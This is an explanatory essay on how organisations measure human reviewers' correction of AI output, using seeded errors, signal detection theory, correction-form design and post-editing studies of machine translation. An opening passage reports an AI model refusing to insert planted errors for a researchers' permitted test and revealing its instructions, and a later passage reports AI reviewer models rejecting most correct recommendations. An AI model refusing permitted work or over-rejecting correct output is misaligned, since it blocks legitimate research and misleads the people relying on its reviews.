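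Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, tried having the AI model write the errors itself while they were building a test of how well job candidates work with AI. The model refused to state falsehoods about the candidate's materials, and sometimes explained why, which revealed that it had been told to include errors. The researchers now let the model reply normally and use a program to insert the errors afterwards.

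The seeded errors then go into ordinary work, where they must look like real errors. Many airports have long tested security staff in a similar way, by projecting stored images of guns and bombs onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that staff at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. But staff who rated 600 of these images found about a third unrealistic, for instance because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. If staff learn to spot the fakes rather than the weapons, the 88% figure overstates how well they detect real threats.

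Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly because people tend to miss rare targets. If a system normally errs in 2% of cases and seeding raises that to 12%, reviewers may become more suspicious than usual. Adding a few seeded errors each week for months is safer than adding many at once.

The organiser counts undercorrection among the seeded errors and overcorrection among the correct outputs. Litvak did not count false objections, so a system that caught 71 of the 100 errors may have raised few false alarms or hundreds. Peh and colleagues also plant statements that are true but surprising, to see whether people leave them alone. Someone should check every change a reviewer makes to an unseeded output, since the reviewer may have found a real, previously unknown error. A seeded error counts as corrected only if the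 replacement is right. Any seeded error that a reviewer misses must be removed before the work reaches a customer or patient.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a new correction form affects its reviewers. It prepares 200 outputs, of which 20 contain a seeded error and 180 are correct. With the old form, a reviewer corrects an output by typing over it. With the new one, the reviewer must also write a reason and name a supervisor. Two comparable groups of reviewers check the outputs, each using one of the forms. Their typical results are as follows.

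| | Easy correction | Costly correction |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors corrected, out of 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Right outputs changed, out of 180 | 9 | 4 |
| Undercorrection | 40% | 55% |
| Overcorrection | 5% | 2.2% |
| Outputs handled properly, out of 200 | 183 (91.5%) | 185 (92.5%) |

With the new form, reviewers miss three more errors but make five fewer needless changes, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. The drop in needless changes has the larger effect because right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. The acceptance rate also rises, from 89.5% to 93.5%. A manager who saw only accuracy and acceptance would probably conclude that the new form was working and the AI system was improving.

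### Telling poor eyesight from reluctance

Reviewers may correct fewer errors because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they now want more proof before they object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

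In this theory, each output looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look worse than right ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects when an output looks worse than a threshold, written $c$. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Both are in standard deviations, and $c$ is zero when the threshold lies halfway between the two averages.

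The calculation needs only two rates. $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, or one minus the undercorrection rate. $F$ is the overcorrection rate. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with $z(0.5) = 0$.

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

With easy correction, $H$ is 0.60 and $F$ is 0.05:

$$d' = 0.253 - (-1.645) = 1.90 \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.253 - 1.645) = 0.70$$

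With costly correction, $H$ is 0.45 and $F$ is 0.022:

$$d' = -0.126 - (-2.010) = 1.88 \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.126 - 2.010) = 1.07$$

These reviewers' sensitivity, or ability to tell correct output from incorrect output, has hardly changed, but their threshold for objecting is much higher because objecting has become more trouble. They therefore let more errors pass, and training them to recognise errors would not address the cause.

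The pattern would be different if the new form had led reviewers to check only half the outputs, chosen at random, and accept the rest unread. Both rates would halve, to 0.30 and 0.025, giving a $d'$ of 1.44 and a $c$ of 1.24. A clear fall in sensitivity therefore suggests that reviewers are skipping checks, and the time log can help confirm it.

Peh and colleagues give a formula for where the threshold ought to be. It uses a likelihood ratio, $\beta$, which is how many times more likely the reviewer's impression would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. The best policy is to object when this ratio exceeds

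$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\text{chance that the output is right}}{\text{chance that it is wrong}} \times \frac{\text{value of leaving a right output alone} + \text{harm of a needless change}}{\text{value of fixing an error} + \text{harm of missing one}}$$

Extra work on every correction makes a needless change worse and fixing an error less attractive. Both effects raise $\beta^{*}$, so a sensible reviewer will object less often. In the example, the reviewers' actual thresholds correspond to ratios of about 3.7 with the old form and 7.5 with the new one (the ratio is $e^{d'c}$). If the reviewers know that there are nine right outputs for each wrong one, then with the old form they act as if handling a wrong output properly mattered 2.4 times as much as handling a right one properly, and with the new form only 1.2 times as much. An organisation can compare these figures with how much a missed error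 and a needless change actually harm it.

Thresholds can also shift towards too many objections. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to review recommendations that gave varying amounts of detail about how they had been checked. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Counting only the errors caught would not have revealed this increase.

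The formulas fail if a reviewer corrects all 20 seeded errors, because $z(1)$ is infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues also use, is to add 0.5 to the number of errors corrected and 1 to the total, giving 20.5 out of 21. The same adjustment applies to the overcorrection rate.

### Fabricated cheating alerts at Duolingo

Duolingo has used seeded errors to test experienced staff at their normal work. People take its online English test at home, and the results can affect university admissions and visas. Software flags possible cheating, and trained proctors then review the recording and decide. One kind of alert uses the rhythm of keystrokes to flag possible copy-typing, which means typing out a text while reading it instead of composing an answer.

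The team took past sessions in which nobody had cheated and attached fabricated copy-typing alerts pointing to particular moments. Proctors received them as ordinary work, and their decisions had no effect on the test takers. According to Lee, these proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks, yet they upheld half of the fabricated alerts, an undercorrection rate of 50%. Each of these mistakes would have been a false accusation of cheating.

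The two figures are compatible because a proctor can score well by upholding every alert if most alerts are right. A high score therefore does not show that the proctor will reject a false alert.

Duolingo then changed the proctors' instructions but left the software as it was. The new guidelines required proctors to treat an alert as preliminary and find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. The estimated rejection rate rose from 50% to 71% for fabricated alerts and from 9% to 13% for genuine ones. If every rejection of a genuine alert was a mistake, proctors became more willing to overrule the software (their threshold for objecting fell from 0.67 to 0.29) and somewhat better at telling fabricated alerts from genuine ones (their sensitivity rose from 1.34 to 1.68).

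The drop in the threshold is more believable than the other change. Some of the genuine alerts may have been wrong, in which case proctors were right to reject them. The team also compared two consecutive studies without randomly assigning proctors to the old or new guidelines, so something else may have changed between them.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Twenty seeded errors per form are too few to compare the two forms reliably. In the worked example, reviewers missed 8 of 20 errors with the old form and 11 of 20 with the new one. The 95% confidence intervals for the true undercorrection rates are about 19% to 64% for the old form and 32% to 77% for the new one, which overlap so much that chance alone could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 55%, the organisation would need about 170 seeded errors for each form. If one output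 in ten contains a seeded error, that means about 1,700 outputs for each form.

Even a reviewer who catches all 20 seeded errors could have a true undercorrection rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59. Lijo uses the same arithmetic to work out when people could stop checking an AI system altogether. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of its drafts are wrong, they would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

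Showing the same 20 errors to ten reviewers gives 200 results, but these are less informative than results from 200 different errors. If three of the 20 are very hard to see, all ten reviewers will probably miss them. A team learns more by varying the errors and collecting results over time. If it handles 1,000 outputs a week and plants an error in 1% of them, it will have 170 results after 17 weeks.

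## Choosing between a flag, a mark and a full correction

Designers of a review screen must decide what reviewers have to supply when they find an error. A flag only indicates that an output is wrong. A mark also shows where the error is, for instance by highlighting a word. A full correction replaces the wrong output with a right one. A flag takes the least work, so it should lead reviewers to report more errors, but it may also lead them to flag more correct outputs.

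### Having to type the right value

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues tested this choice directly. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Half the participants saw the screen with the empty box and had to type the right value whenever they chose "Incorrect". The other half only had to choose "Incorrect", so objecting took one click, the same as accepting.

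The researchers also varied two other things at random, which made eight groups. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI last. Half the participants learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 everyone earned. The results are for the last seven figures, of which four were wrong and three were right.

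People who had to type a value made fewer corrections, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell. We can estimate the size of these changes from a regression table in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the paper. Averaged over the other conditions, the typing requirement raised undercorrection from roughly 31% to 36% and lowered overcorrection from roughly 36% to 29%. In signal detection terms, people's threshold for objecting rose, but their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones hardly changed. The rise in undercorrection varied between groups, and it was too small to distinguish from chance among people who were offered no bonus and saw three right figures first.

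Requiring people to type the right value may affect their answers because they have to know that value. The typing itself takes only a few seconds, and participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven figures. If the screen requires only a click, someone with a vague doubt can choose "Incorrect" and move on. If they must also enter a correction, the same person has to come up with a better figure, and may accept the AI's figure if they can't. This would suppress some groundless objections along with some justified ones, which fits the results, though Beck and colleagues did not test the explanation.

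### Why accuracy did not fall

Participants who had to type a value handled 68% of the figures properly, while the others handled 66% properly. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Yet Beck's regression showed no change in accuracy. The abstract of the final paper, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, mentions the drop in corrections and the rise in accepted errors, but not the drop in overcorrection or any effect of the typing requirement on accuracy. Someone who reads only the abstract would probably think that the requirement made the reviews worse.

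The two accuracy results probably differ because the regression compares people who spent similar amounts of time on the task. People spent longer when they had to type values, and the fastest quarter of participants were the least accurate. If the box improved some people's accuracy by slowing them down, the regression counts that gain as an effect of time spent, not of the box. The plain comparison of 68% with 66% is therefore a better guide for designers to what happens when a form requires a value. The full effect on undercorrection may likewise be smaller than the rise from 31% to 36%, since those rates also come from the regression.

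The gain in accuracy is still weak evidence that the box improved anyone's judgement. One of the three correct figures came from a report by the phone maker BlackBerry, and only 21% of participants accepted it. To see that it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. If each type of planted error appeared once among the last seven figures, this one accounted for about four-fifths of all rejections of correct figures. Anything that makes people more reluctant to object will then raise accuracy, even if they understand the table no better.

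### Which errors people caught

The type of error made far more difference than the form did. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits, about 77% of real numbers taken from the wrong year or scope, and only 31% of figures that broke one of the rules at the foot of the screen. Reviewers can spot a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but they have to understand a rule to see that a figure breaks it. An easier form won't help a reviewer who lacks that knowledge, and Beck recommends expert review for such cases.

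The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure. A higher bonus helped in the maze experiments, where participants could earn it on every maze they got right. Here only the top tenth would get anything, and £0.75 may not have seemed worth the effort. Participants may also have been trying hard already, since some wrote to the researchers to say how motivated they were.

The accuracy of the first three figures made no difference either. The rule for when checking is worthwhile predicts that people check more after seeing several errors, and this result does not support that prediction. But three figures gave participants little to learn from, and some will have missed the early errors.

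Accuracy did vary with attitudes to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more right figures, but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Goulas and colleagues found a similar pattern among the Greek teachers, where those who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to the AI's score.

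Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. That seems too strong, because in the dissertation's table both time spent and ethnicity are associated with larger differences in undercorrection than attitudes are. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may just be correlated with something else that makes people careful. Still, they sensibly point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do and may therefore miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

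### Marking a sentence or rewriting it

In translation, a reviewer can highlight the wrong words instead of rewriting the sentence. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had ten people do both with machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Eight studied translation or interpreting, and two studied computational linguistics. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the errors in another 100, and chose between correcting and marking for a further 100.

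Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, a difference of 42 seconds on average. Participants left 26.2% of the sentences untouched when marking, but only 0.29% when correcting. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

These are not undercorrection rates, because nobody established separately which sentences contained errors. Kreutzer and colleagues read the corrections and found that participants had often changed translations that were already accurate and fluent. For example, in translating "It was a thick forest", the machine had chosen the wrong German word for "thick". The participant fixed that, but also replaced "Es war" ("it was"), which was fine, with the wordier "Es handelte sich um".

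Marking has the opposite weakness, since people cannot highlight a missing word. The machine left "ordinarily" out of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", and the participant who marked that sentence could not show the omission. Participants could not mark wrong word order either. Some sentences they left unmarked may therefore have contained errors they noticed but could not report.

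Participants also agreed less with each other about how much of a sentence was wrong when they marked it (0.20 out of a possible 1) than when they corrected it (0.54). When the same sentence came up again later, people were less consistent with their own earlier marks (0.52) than with their earlier corrections (0.82). However, everyone corrected first and marked afterwards, so practice could have made the marking faster, and tiredness could have made it less consistent.

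Later work suggests that marks can be more reliable than this. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) proposes a scheme in which people highlight the errors in a translation, rate how serious each one is, and then score the translation as a whole. People using it agreed more with each other and with themselves than people using MQM, an established scheme in which trained experts also classify every error. They were also 32% faster. Without the overall score, the marks gave worse results.

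### When more work leads to more changes

The emissions and translation experiments seem to contradict each other. In the emissions experiment, people objected less when objecting took more work. In the translation experiment, people whose task took more work changed nearly every sentence, although they could have left any sentence alone with one click on "submit". They earned a flat €100, so every unnecessary edit lowered their hourly pay.

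The difference may lie in what people thought their job was. The emissions reviewers had to say whether a figure was correct, and "yes" was an acceptable answer. The translators were told to correct the text and given an open field to do it in. Almost any sentence can be phrased another way, so leaving one untouched may have felt like not doing the work. If so, people's behavior depends on more than the effort a form requires. Designers who ask for full corrections should tell reviewers that an unchanged output is a normal result, and should count needless changes as well as missed errors.

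When the translators could choose, they marked 61.9% of the sentences. Most of those who explained how they chose said they marked when single words were wrong, which saved them from looking up a replacement, and corrected when words were missing or out of order. But six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though they all agreed it was slower.

Marks may be enough if the purpose is to train the system. Kreutzer and colleagues trained the translation system further, separately on the corrections and on the marks. In both cases, its translation edit rate on new sentences fell from 58.6% to 57.4%. When they used only a fifth of the corrections, about as many as people could make in the time the marks took, the rate fell to 57.9%.

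### Errors of meaning that survive correction

Although the translators rewrote almost every sentence, they left some serious errors in. One speaker mentioned software called "cadnano". The machine changed the name to "Caboano", and the error remained in the corrected translation. Another speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today." In the reference translation, "today" describes the ocean, but in the machine's version it describes when the speaker was looking. A participant kept that reading and changed "today" to "daily", which took the sentence even further from the original.

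Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people whisper it to each other. An error that changes the meaning but still reads fluently can survive correction, particularly when the sentence has more obvious faults. These errors are hard to find later, because the log shows that a person worked on the sentence and the next reader has no reason to suspect it.

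So an organisation cannot treat a full correction as proof that the reviewer checked everything. A replacement value can also stay too close to the AI's answer, as many of the Greek teachers' grades did.

### One-click acceptance and missing labels

Reviewers sometimes have to add what the AI left out as well as judge what it produced. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this with 18 clinicians, mostly third- or fourth-year medical students. The clinicians had to find every medical term in a set of clinical notes and match each one to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. This takes expertise because terms can be ambiguous. For example, "dc" can mean stopping a drug or discharging a patient.

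In the first stage, participants selected a term themselves, and most of them then saw ten suggested labels. The suggestions cut the median time per term from six seconds to three. People usually noticed when the right label was missing from the list, and searched for it themselves more than 80% of the time. When the researchers had removed a label that the system would normally have suggested, people searched only 73% of the time and labelled only 53% of those terms correctly, compared with 76% for the other participants.

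In the second stage, the system had already selected many of the terms and filled in a label for each. Participants could accept a suggestion with one click on a green tick, change the label, or remove the suggestion with a red cross. They accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions. The median participant also accepted 17% of the wrong labels, and individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%. For a patient with a persistent cough, the system suggested the concept "persistence", and ten people accepted it, though they could have seen with one click that it was defined as mental perseverance.

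One group also saw suggestions on text that needed no label, such as the word "sister", and kept a third of them on average. Removing a suggestion took one click, the same as accepting it, so the effort of correcting cannot explain why people kept them. Most suggestions were right, and people who had accepted dozens in a row may have stopped reading them closely. Making rejection as easy as acceptance removes one obstacle, but people still have to be willing to check.

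The suggestions also led people to label less of the rest of the note. The median participant labelled 58% of the harder terms that had no suggestion, compared with 74% among participants who saw no prefilled labels. The comparison group had only three people, but each participant's own earlier results support the finding. From the first stage to the second, the share of these terms that people labelled fell by 12% on average among those who now had prefilled labels, and rose by 4% among those who did not.

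None of them noticed the drop. All of those with prefilled labels said the suggestions had made it easier to label the remaining terms. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, reports a 350-person experiment in which AI suggestions also made people more confident in their work but not faster. Asking reviewers whether they are still being thorough is therefore not a useful check. Choosing more skilled reviewers may not help either, since the participant who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had been more accurate than average in the first stage.

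Prefilled labels also helped participants label slightly more terms correctly overall, because people working unaided forget some of the easy ones. Participants with prefilled labels were about 30% faster when a suggestion was right, but took about five seconds longer than those working unaided when its label was wrong.

People do not always accept prefilled suggestions so readily. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who labelled ambiguous videos kept 24.2% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled half, but deleted none. Perhaps every segment contained something worth labelling, or perhaps people find it more natural to adjust a suggestion than to delete it.

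### When each response fits

A flag is the right choice when reviewers can tell that something is wrong but can't fix it, or when a missed error does much more harm than a needless objection. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's outputs and another correct the flagged ones, so that objecting takes the judges no more effort than accepting.

If errors are rare, the people making corrections will see many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 figures are wrong, and the judges flag 70% of the wrong figures and 10% of the right ones. They pass on 35 real errors and 95 figures that were fine. At 48 seconds each, rechecking these 130 figures takes an hour and 44 minutes, on top of more than 13 hours for the first round. That is little extra time for catching more errors, as long as the people making corrections do not start dismissing flags because most of them are wrong.

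A full correction makes more sense when whoever finds the error also learns the right answer, as with an emissions figure from the wrong year. A colleague who received only a flag would have to reread the table. Full corrections also suit outputs that will be used immediately, and work in which needless objections waste a lot of time. If over-editing is a risk, the instructions should ask for the smallest change that makes the output right.

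Marks are most useful for long outputs, where a bare flag would leave someone else searching for the problem, and for feedback that will train the system. The screen also needs a way to report omissions, as the translators in Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment requested. In translation, reviewers can do this by marking the source text, where the missing words still appear. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional translators highlighted errors in the translation and, where applicable, the corresponding words in the source text, then submitted a minimal correction and could add a comment.

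One screen can also offer several responses. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand Urdu, describes a screen on which people checked multiple-choice questions. They could pick an answer, choose "unsure / skip", edit the text, or flag the question and explain why. An "unsure" option is useful because, without it, a reviewer with an unresolved doubt will often accept the output. For the emissions figures, the software could save the flag as soon as the reviewer clicks "Incorrect" and then show an optional box for the right value, so that someone who can't supply the value can still report the error.

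When reviewers can choose how to respond, the organisation should record which response each reviewer used. Kreutzer and colleagues' participants did not agree on which sentences to mark and which to correct, so a difference between two reviewers' edit rates may reflect their working preferences rather than the number of errors they found.

To catch what the AI leaves out, Levy and colleagues suggest that one person label the note without seeing the AI's suggestions, and that another then use them to fill in whatever is missing. This loses much of the time that the suggestions save, so it makes most sense when a missing label would do more harm than slower labelling.

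## Correcting machine translation

Translators have corrected machine output for pay longer than any other profession. *Post-editing in practice*, an overview from 2019, notes that machine translations meant for the public needed human editing decades ago. Researchers have therefore been able to study the same job as machine translation improved.

### The job and its rules

A post-editor usually sees the source text and the machine's draft side by side, one segment (a sentence or short phrase) at a time. *LangMark* (2025) describes how professional linguists post-edited more than 200,000 segments of marketing text from the software company Smartsheet. They had glossaries and lists of terms to leave untranslated, and went through regular quality assessments. Many of the drafts were good sentences that did not fit the context. In one, the system had translated "pitch", in its business sense,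 as the German word for tar.

Light post-editing makes a draft understandable but leaves clumsy wording alone, which may be enough for an internal email. Full post-editing aims for the quality of a human translation. The international standard ISO 18587 covers only full post-editing. According to ISO (2017), it sets requirements for both the process and the post-editors' skills. The German standards body, DIN (2026), invited public comments until 11 November on a draft revision that applies to "non-human translation output". ATC, a British association of translation companies, says the revision adds a clause and an annex to help project managers decide whether post-editing suits a text.

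Post-editors are generally supposed to keep as much of the draft as possible. The LangMark linguists made the necessary edits "rather than rewriting the translation". This rule saves time and discourages the needless rewriting that Kreutzer and colleagues saw. But it also gives post-editors a reason to leave doubtful phrases alone, so they probably leave more errors uncorrected.

### The break-even point

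A draft is worth correcting only if checking and repairing it takes less time than a new translation would. Suppose a translator needs 180 seconds to translate a 20-word sentence from scratch. Comparing a machine draft with the source takes 60 seconds, and each repair takes 30. With $n$ repairs, the two ways of working take equally long when

$$60 + 30n = 180, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 4$$

With three repairs, post-editing saves 30 seconds. With five, it wastes 30.

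But the translator has to check the draft to find out how many repairs it needs. At that point even a draft with five errors is worth fixing, because the repairs take 150 seconds and a new translation takes 180. The more important decision is the project manager's, who chooses for a whole text in advance. Suppose 70% of the drafts need one repair, and the other 30% are so poor that the translator checks them and then starts again. The average sentence takes

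$$0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 240 = 135 \text{ seconds}$$

which is a quarter less than translating from scratch. With these figures, post-editing stops saving time once more than 60% of the drafts are unusable.

These times are for a full check against the source. A translator who reads only the draft might spend 20 seconds reading, fix one obvious error and finish after a total of 50 seconds, without noticing that the draft has left out the word "not". *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) cites an earlier study in which students largely ignored the source text unless they had to read it first, and left about half of the machine's errors uncorrected.

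### What changed with neural systems

Around 2016, neural systems began to replace statistical ones. Statistical systems piece sentences together from phrases that often correspond in existing translations. Neural systems use a neural network to generate sentences that usually sound more natural.

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared students' post-editing of output from Google's statistical and neural systems. In 2014, 43 students post-edited the statistical system's Japanese translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, 28 students with similar English ability post-edited the neural system's translation of the same passage.

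| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Perceived effort (translating from scratch = 100%) | 75% | 79% |

The better drafts led to better final texts, with fewer than half as many major errors. But undercorrection rose from about 22% to 32%, and the students did not find the work any easier (the difference in perceived effort could easily be due to chance). The rise in undercorrection may also be due to chance. Yamada presents it as a finding in the abstract, but says in the conclusion that the correction rates did not differ significantly. The neural draft had only ten major errors, so the gap amounts to about one error per student.

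Yamada thinks neural errors are harder to correct because they resemble the students' own. The statistical draft contained untranslated words and broken syntax, which are easy to see. The most common error in the neural draft, as in the students' own work, was a natural-sounding sentence with the wrong meaning. In the source text, Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT Computer, but in the neural draft he moved there. That sentence accounted for 38% of the errors students left in. They edited it less than average, so most of them probably never noticed the problem.

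Another sentence was hard to repair, whereas the first was hard to check. The system had translated "credited", as in a film credit, as "became a member". Students edited this sentence more than average, but some only replaced the error with another, "invested money".

The same two sentences also gave the most trouble in 2014, so the later students may have been just as careful. The neural system no longer made many of the errors that were easy to correct, and this alone would lower the share of errors that students corrected. An organisation that compares undercorrection before and after a system upgrade has the same problem, which it can avoid by seeding the same errors both times.

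Researchers disagree about whether neural drafts take less effort to correct. *What Do Post-Editors Correct?* (Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia, 2021) reviews some studies that found a drop in effort and one, covering four language pairs, that did not. In that study, neural drafts were more fluent but showed no clear improvement in omissions or mistranslations.

### Traces of the draft in the final text

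At the European Commission, a second translator, the reviser, may check a machine translation after a post-editor has corrected it. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) analysed texts from the Commission's German department. When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a wrong term or a style error, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. Vardaro and colleagues suggest that the machine's draft had primed the post-editors, meaning that its wording influenced their own.

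Another possible explanation is that some sentences are hard to translate, and a difficult term can cause trouble for both the machine and the post-editor without either influencing the other. *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing* (2019), a controlled follow-up experiment by the same team, tracked the eye movements and typing of 30 Commission staff as they post-edited 100 sentences. It compared sentences with and without errors, so it can show how people respond to different errors, but a direct test of priming would give people different drafts of the same text.

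### Fluent drafts from large language models

In a small experiment, Scourneau and De Faria Pires had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for varied vocabulary and natural French, without phrasing copied from English. Twelve master's students in translation then each post-edited one of the drafts, assigned at random, and two experienced translators judged the results.

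The plain draft contained 31 errors and the idiomatic one 24. In the plain draft, students left 49.2% of the errors untouched and successfully corrected 30.6%. In the idiomatic draft, they left 70.8% untouched and corrected 15.2%. They tried to fix the rest but failed or only partly succeeded. Students therefore left an average of about 17 errors untouched in the idiomatic draft and 15 in the plain one, even though the idiomatic draft had fewer errors to begin with.

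The final texts based on the idiomatic draft were still not worse overall. The judges found about 22 problems per text, against 27 with the plain draft, counting failed repairs and errors the students introduced. However, they thought some of the errors in the idiomatic draft were more serious.

One of those errors was an omission. The editorial mentions a war that "has horrified European populations", and the idiomatic draft replaced the last two words with "les opinions publiques", leaving out "European". Three of the six students did not restore it. A rephrased draft takes more thought to check than a literal one, because the editor has to compare its meaning with the source instead of matching the two almost word by word. More idiomatic drafts may therefore need less repair but take more effort to check. Scourneau and De Faria Pires also suggest that students trusted the fluent text too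 much, or became less alert because it needed fewer changes.

The experiment also provides better evidence than the Commission texts that drafts influence the final wording. After editing, the texts based on the idiomatic draft still had more varied vocabulary, although the differences in sentence structure had largely disappeared. But the experiment used a single text and twelve students with little post-editing experience. The two drafts also contained different errors, so the higher undercorrection may partly reflect harder errors, as in Yamada's comparison.

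Experienced professionals miss serious errors too. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight translators, most with more than ten years' experience, post-edited Dutch drafts from a language model. The researchers had planted critical errors in the drafts, such as serious omissions and changes involving negation. The translators fixed 62.5% of these errors in ordinary post-editing, compared with about 90% when the software highlighted possible errors. The 62.5% figure is a rough estimate, because each translator met only four planted errors in ordinary post-editing, but it is still low for experienced people who had no time limit.

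Language models can now do a first round of post-editing. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) found that they can match human post-editors with a simple prompt, although giving them the whole document did not consistently improve the result. A person who edits after such a system sees only the errors it missed or introduced. That person's time may be better spent checking that terms and references stay consistent across the document than polishing single sentences.

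### Three systems and two groups of post-editors

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, tested whether knowing the subject helps people correct machine translations. They used abstracts of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. DeepL, Systran and the Commission's eTranslation translated the abstracts from English into French. Sixteen NLP researchers and four people with a background in translation or linguistics corrected the drafts without knowing which system had produced them. Minder and colleagues call the second group "Translators", though they drew it from a pool that included students and professors.

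For the 24 abstracts that both groups had edited, the researchers marked every error and gave each text a quality score, with 100 for a perfect translation. The drafts averaged 62, the NLP experts' edited versions 87, and the translators' 78. According to the published counts, the experts left 19% of the drafts' errors untouched and the translators 37%. The experts also changed 132 passages that were already correct, compared with the translators' 75, and made about a quarter of those 132 worse.

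The translators' results were better when the drafts were better, and worst with eTranslation, which had produced the weakest drafts. Those drafts did not hurt the experts' results, apparently because the experts edited them more heavily. Across all 337 post-edited texts, the experts' edit rate rose from 14% with DeepL to 24% with eTranslation, while the translators' rose only from 7% to 11%. Unlike the translators, recruiters in Dell'Acqua's hiring experiment did worse with the better AI.

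Subject knowledge probably helped the experts, since wrong terms were a large part of the problem and an NLP researcher can recognise them quickly. But the comparison does not separate its effect from other differences between the groups. The organisers had encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers. Authors can check such text easily because they already know what it should mean, and they care about what appears under their name. The translators may also have edited less because they followed the usual rule of making only necessary changes. There were only four translators, so one person could greatly affect the result. All the critical errors in the post-edited texts came from a single text by one translator.

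DeepL produced the best drafts, but Systran's drafts led to the best final texts, which scored 90 on average, compared with 85 for those from DeepL's drafts. A larger share of Systran's errors were in language and terminology, and a smaller share were in meaning. Perhaps post-editors corrected more of Systran's errors because those errors were easier to see, but the sample is small.

### Pay per word

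Post-editing usually pays less per word than translating from scratch, as Álvarez-Vidal and colleagues note. Suppose the translator in the break-even example earns €0.10 per word for a new translation and 40% less for post-editing. The 20-word sentence then brings in €2.00 or €1.20. The hourly earnings depend on how the translator works:

| | Time | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Translate from scratch | 180 seconds | €40.00 |
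| Check against the source, make three repairs | 150 seconds | €28.80 |
| Read only the draft, make one repair | 50 seconds | €86.40 |

When a draft needs three repairs, post-editing saves the client time and money but lowers the translator's hourly earnings. To earn €40 an hour, the translator has to finish in 108 seconds, which leaves time for a full check and only one repair. Reading only the draft pays three times as much per hour as doing the job properly, as long as nobody finds the missed errors.

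It is unclear whether discounts themselves cause shallow checking. Payment per word rewards speed even at the full rate, because extra checking earns nothing. A discount could either increase or reduce the pressure to rush. Translators who need a certain income have to get through more words a day, which leaves less time for each. But a minute spent checking also loses them less money, because they would be paid less for the next sentence too.

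Surveys of the profession cannot establish whether discounts make translators check less. CBTI-BKVT (2025), the Belgian translators' association, asked freelancers about their rates and satisfaction with their income. Even if translators on lower rates missed more errors, the reason might be that clients with small budgets send worse drafts, or that less experienced translators accept lower pay. None of the post-editing studies described here varied pay, so they provide no causal evidence either.

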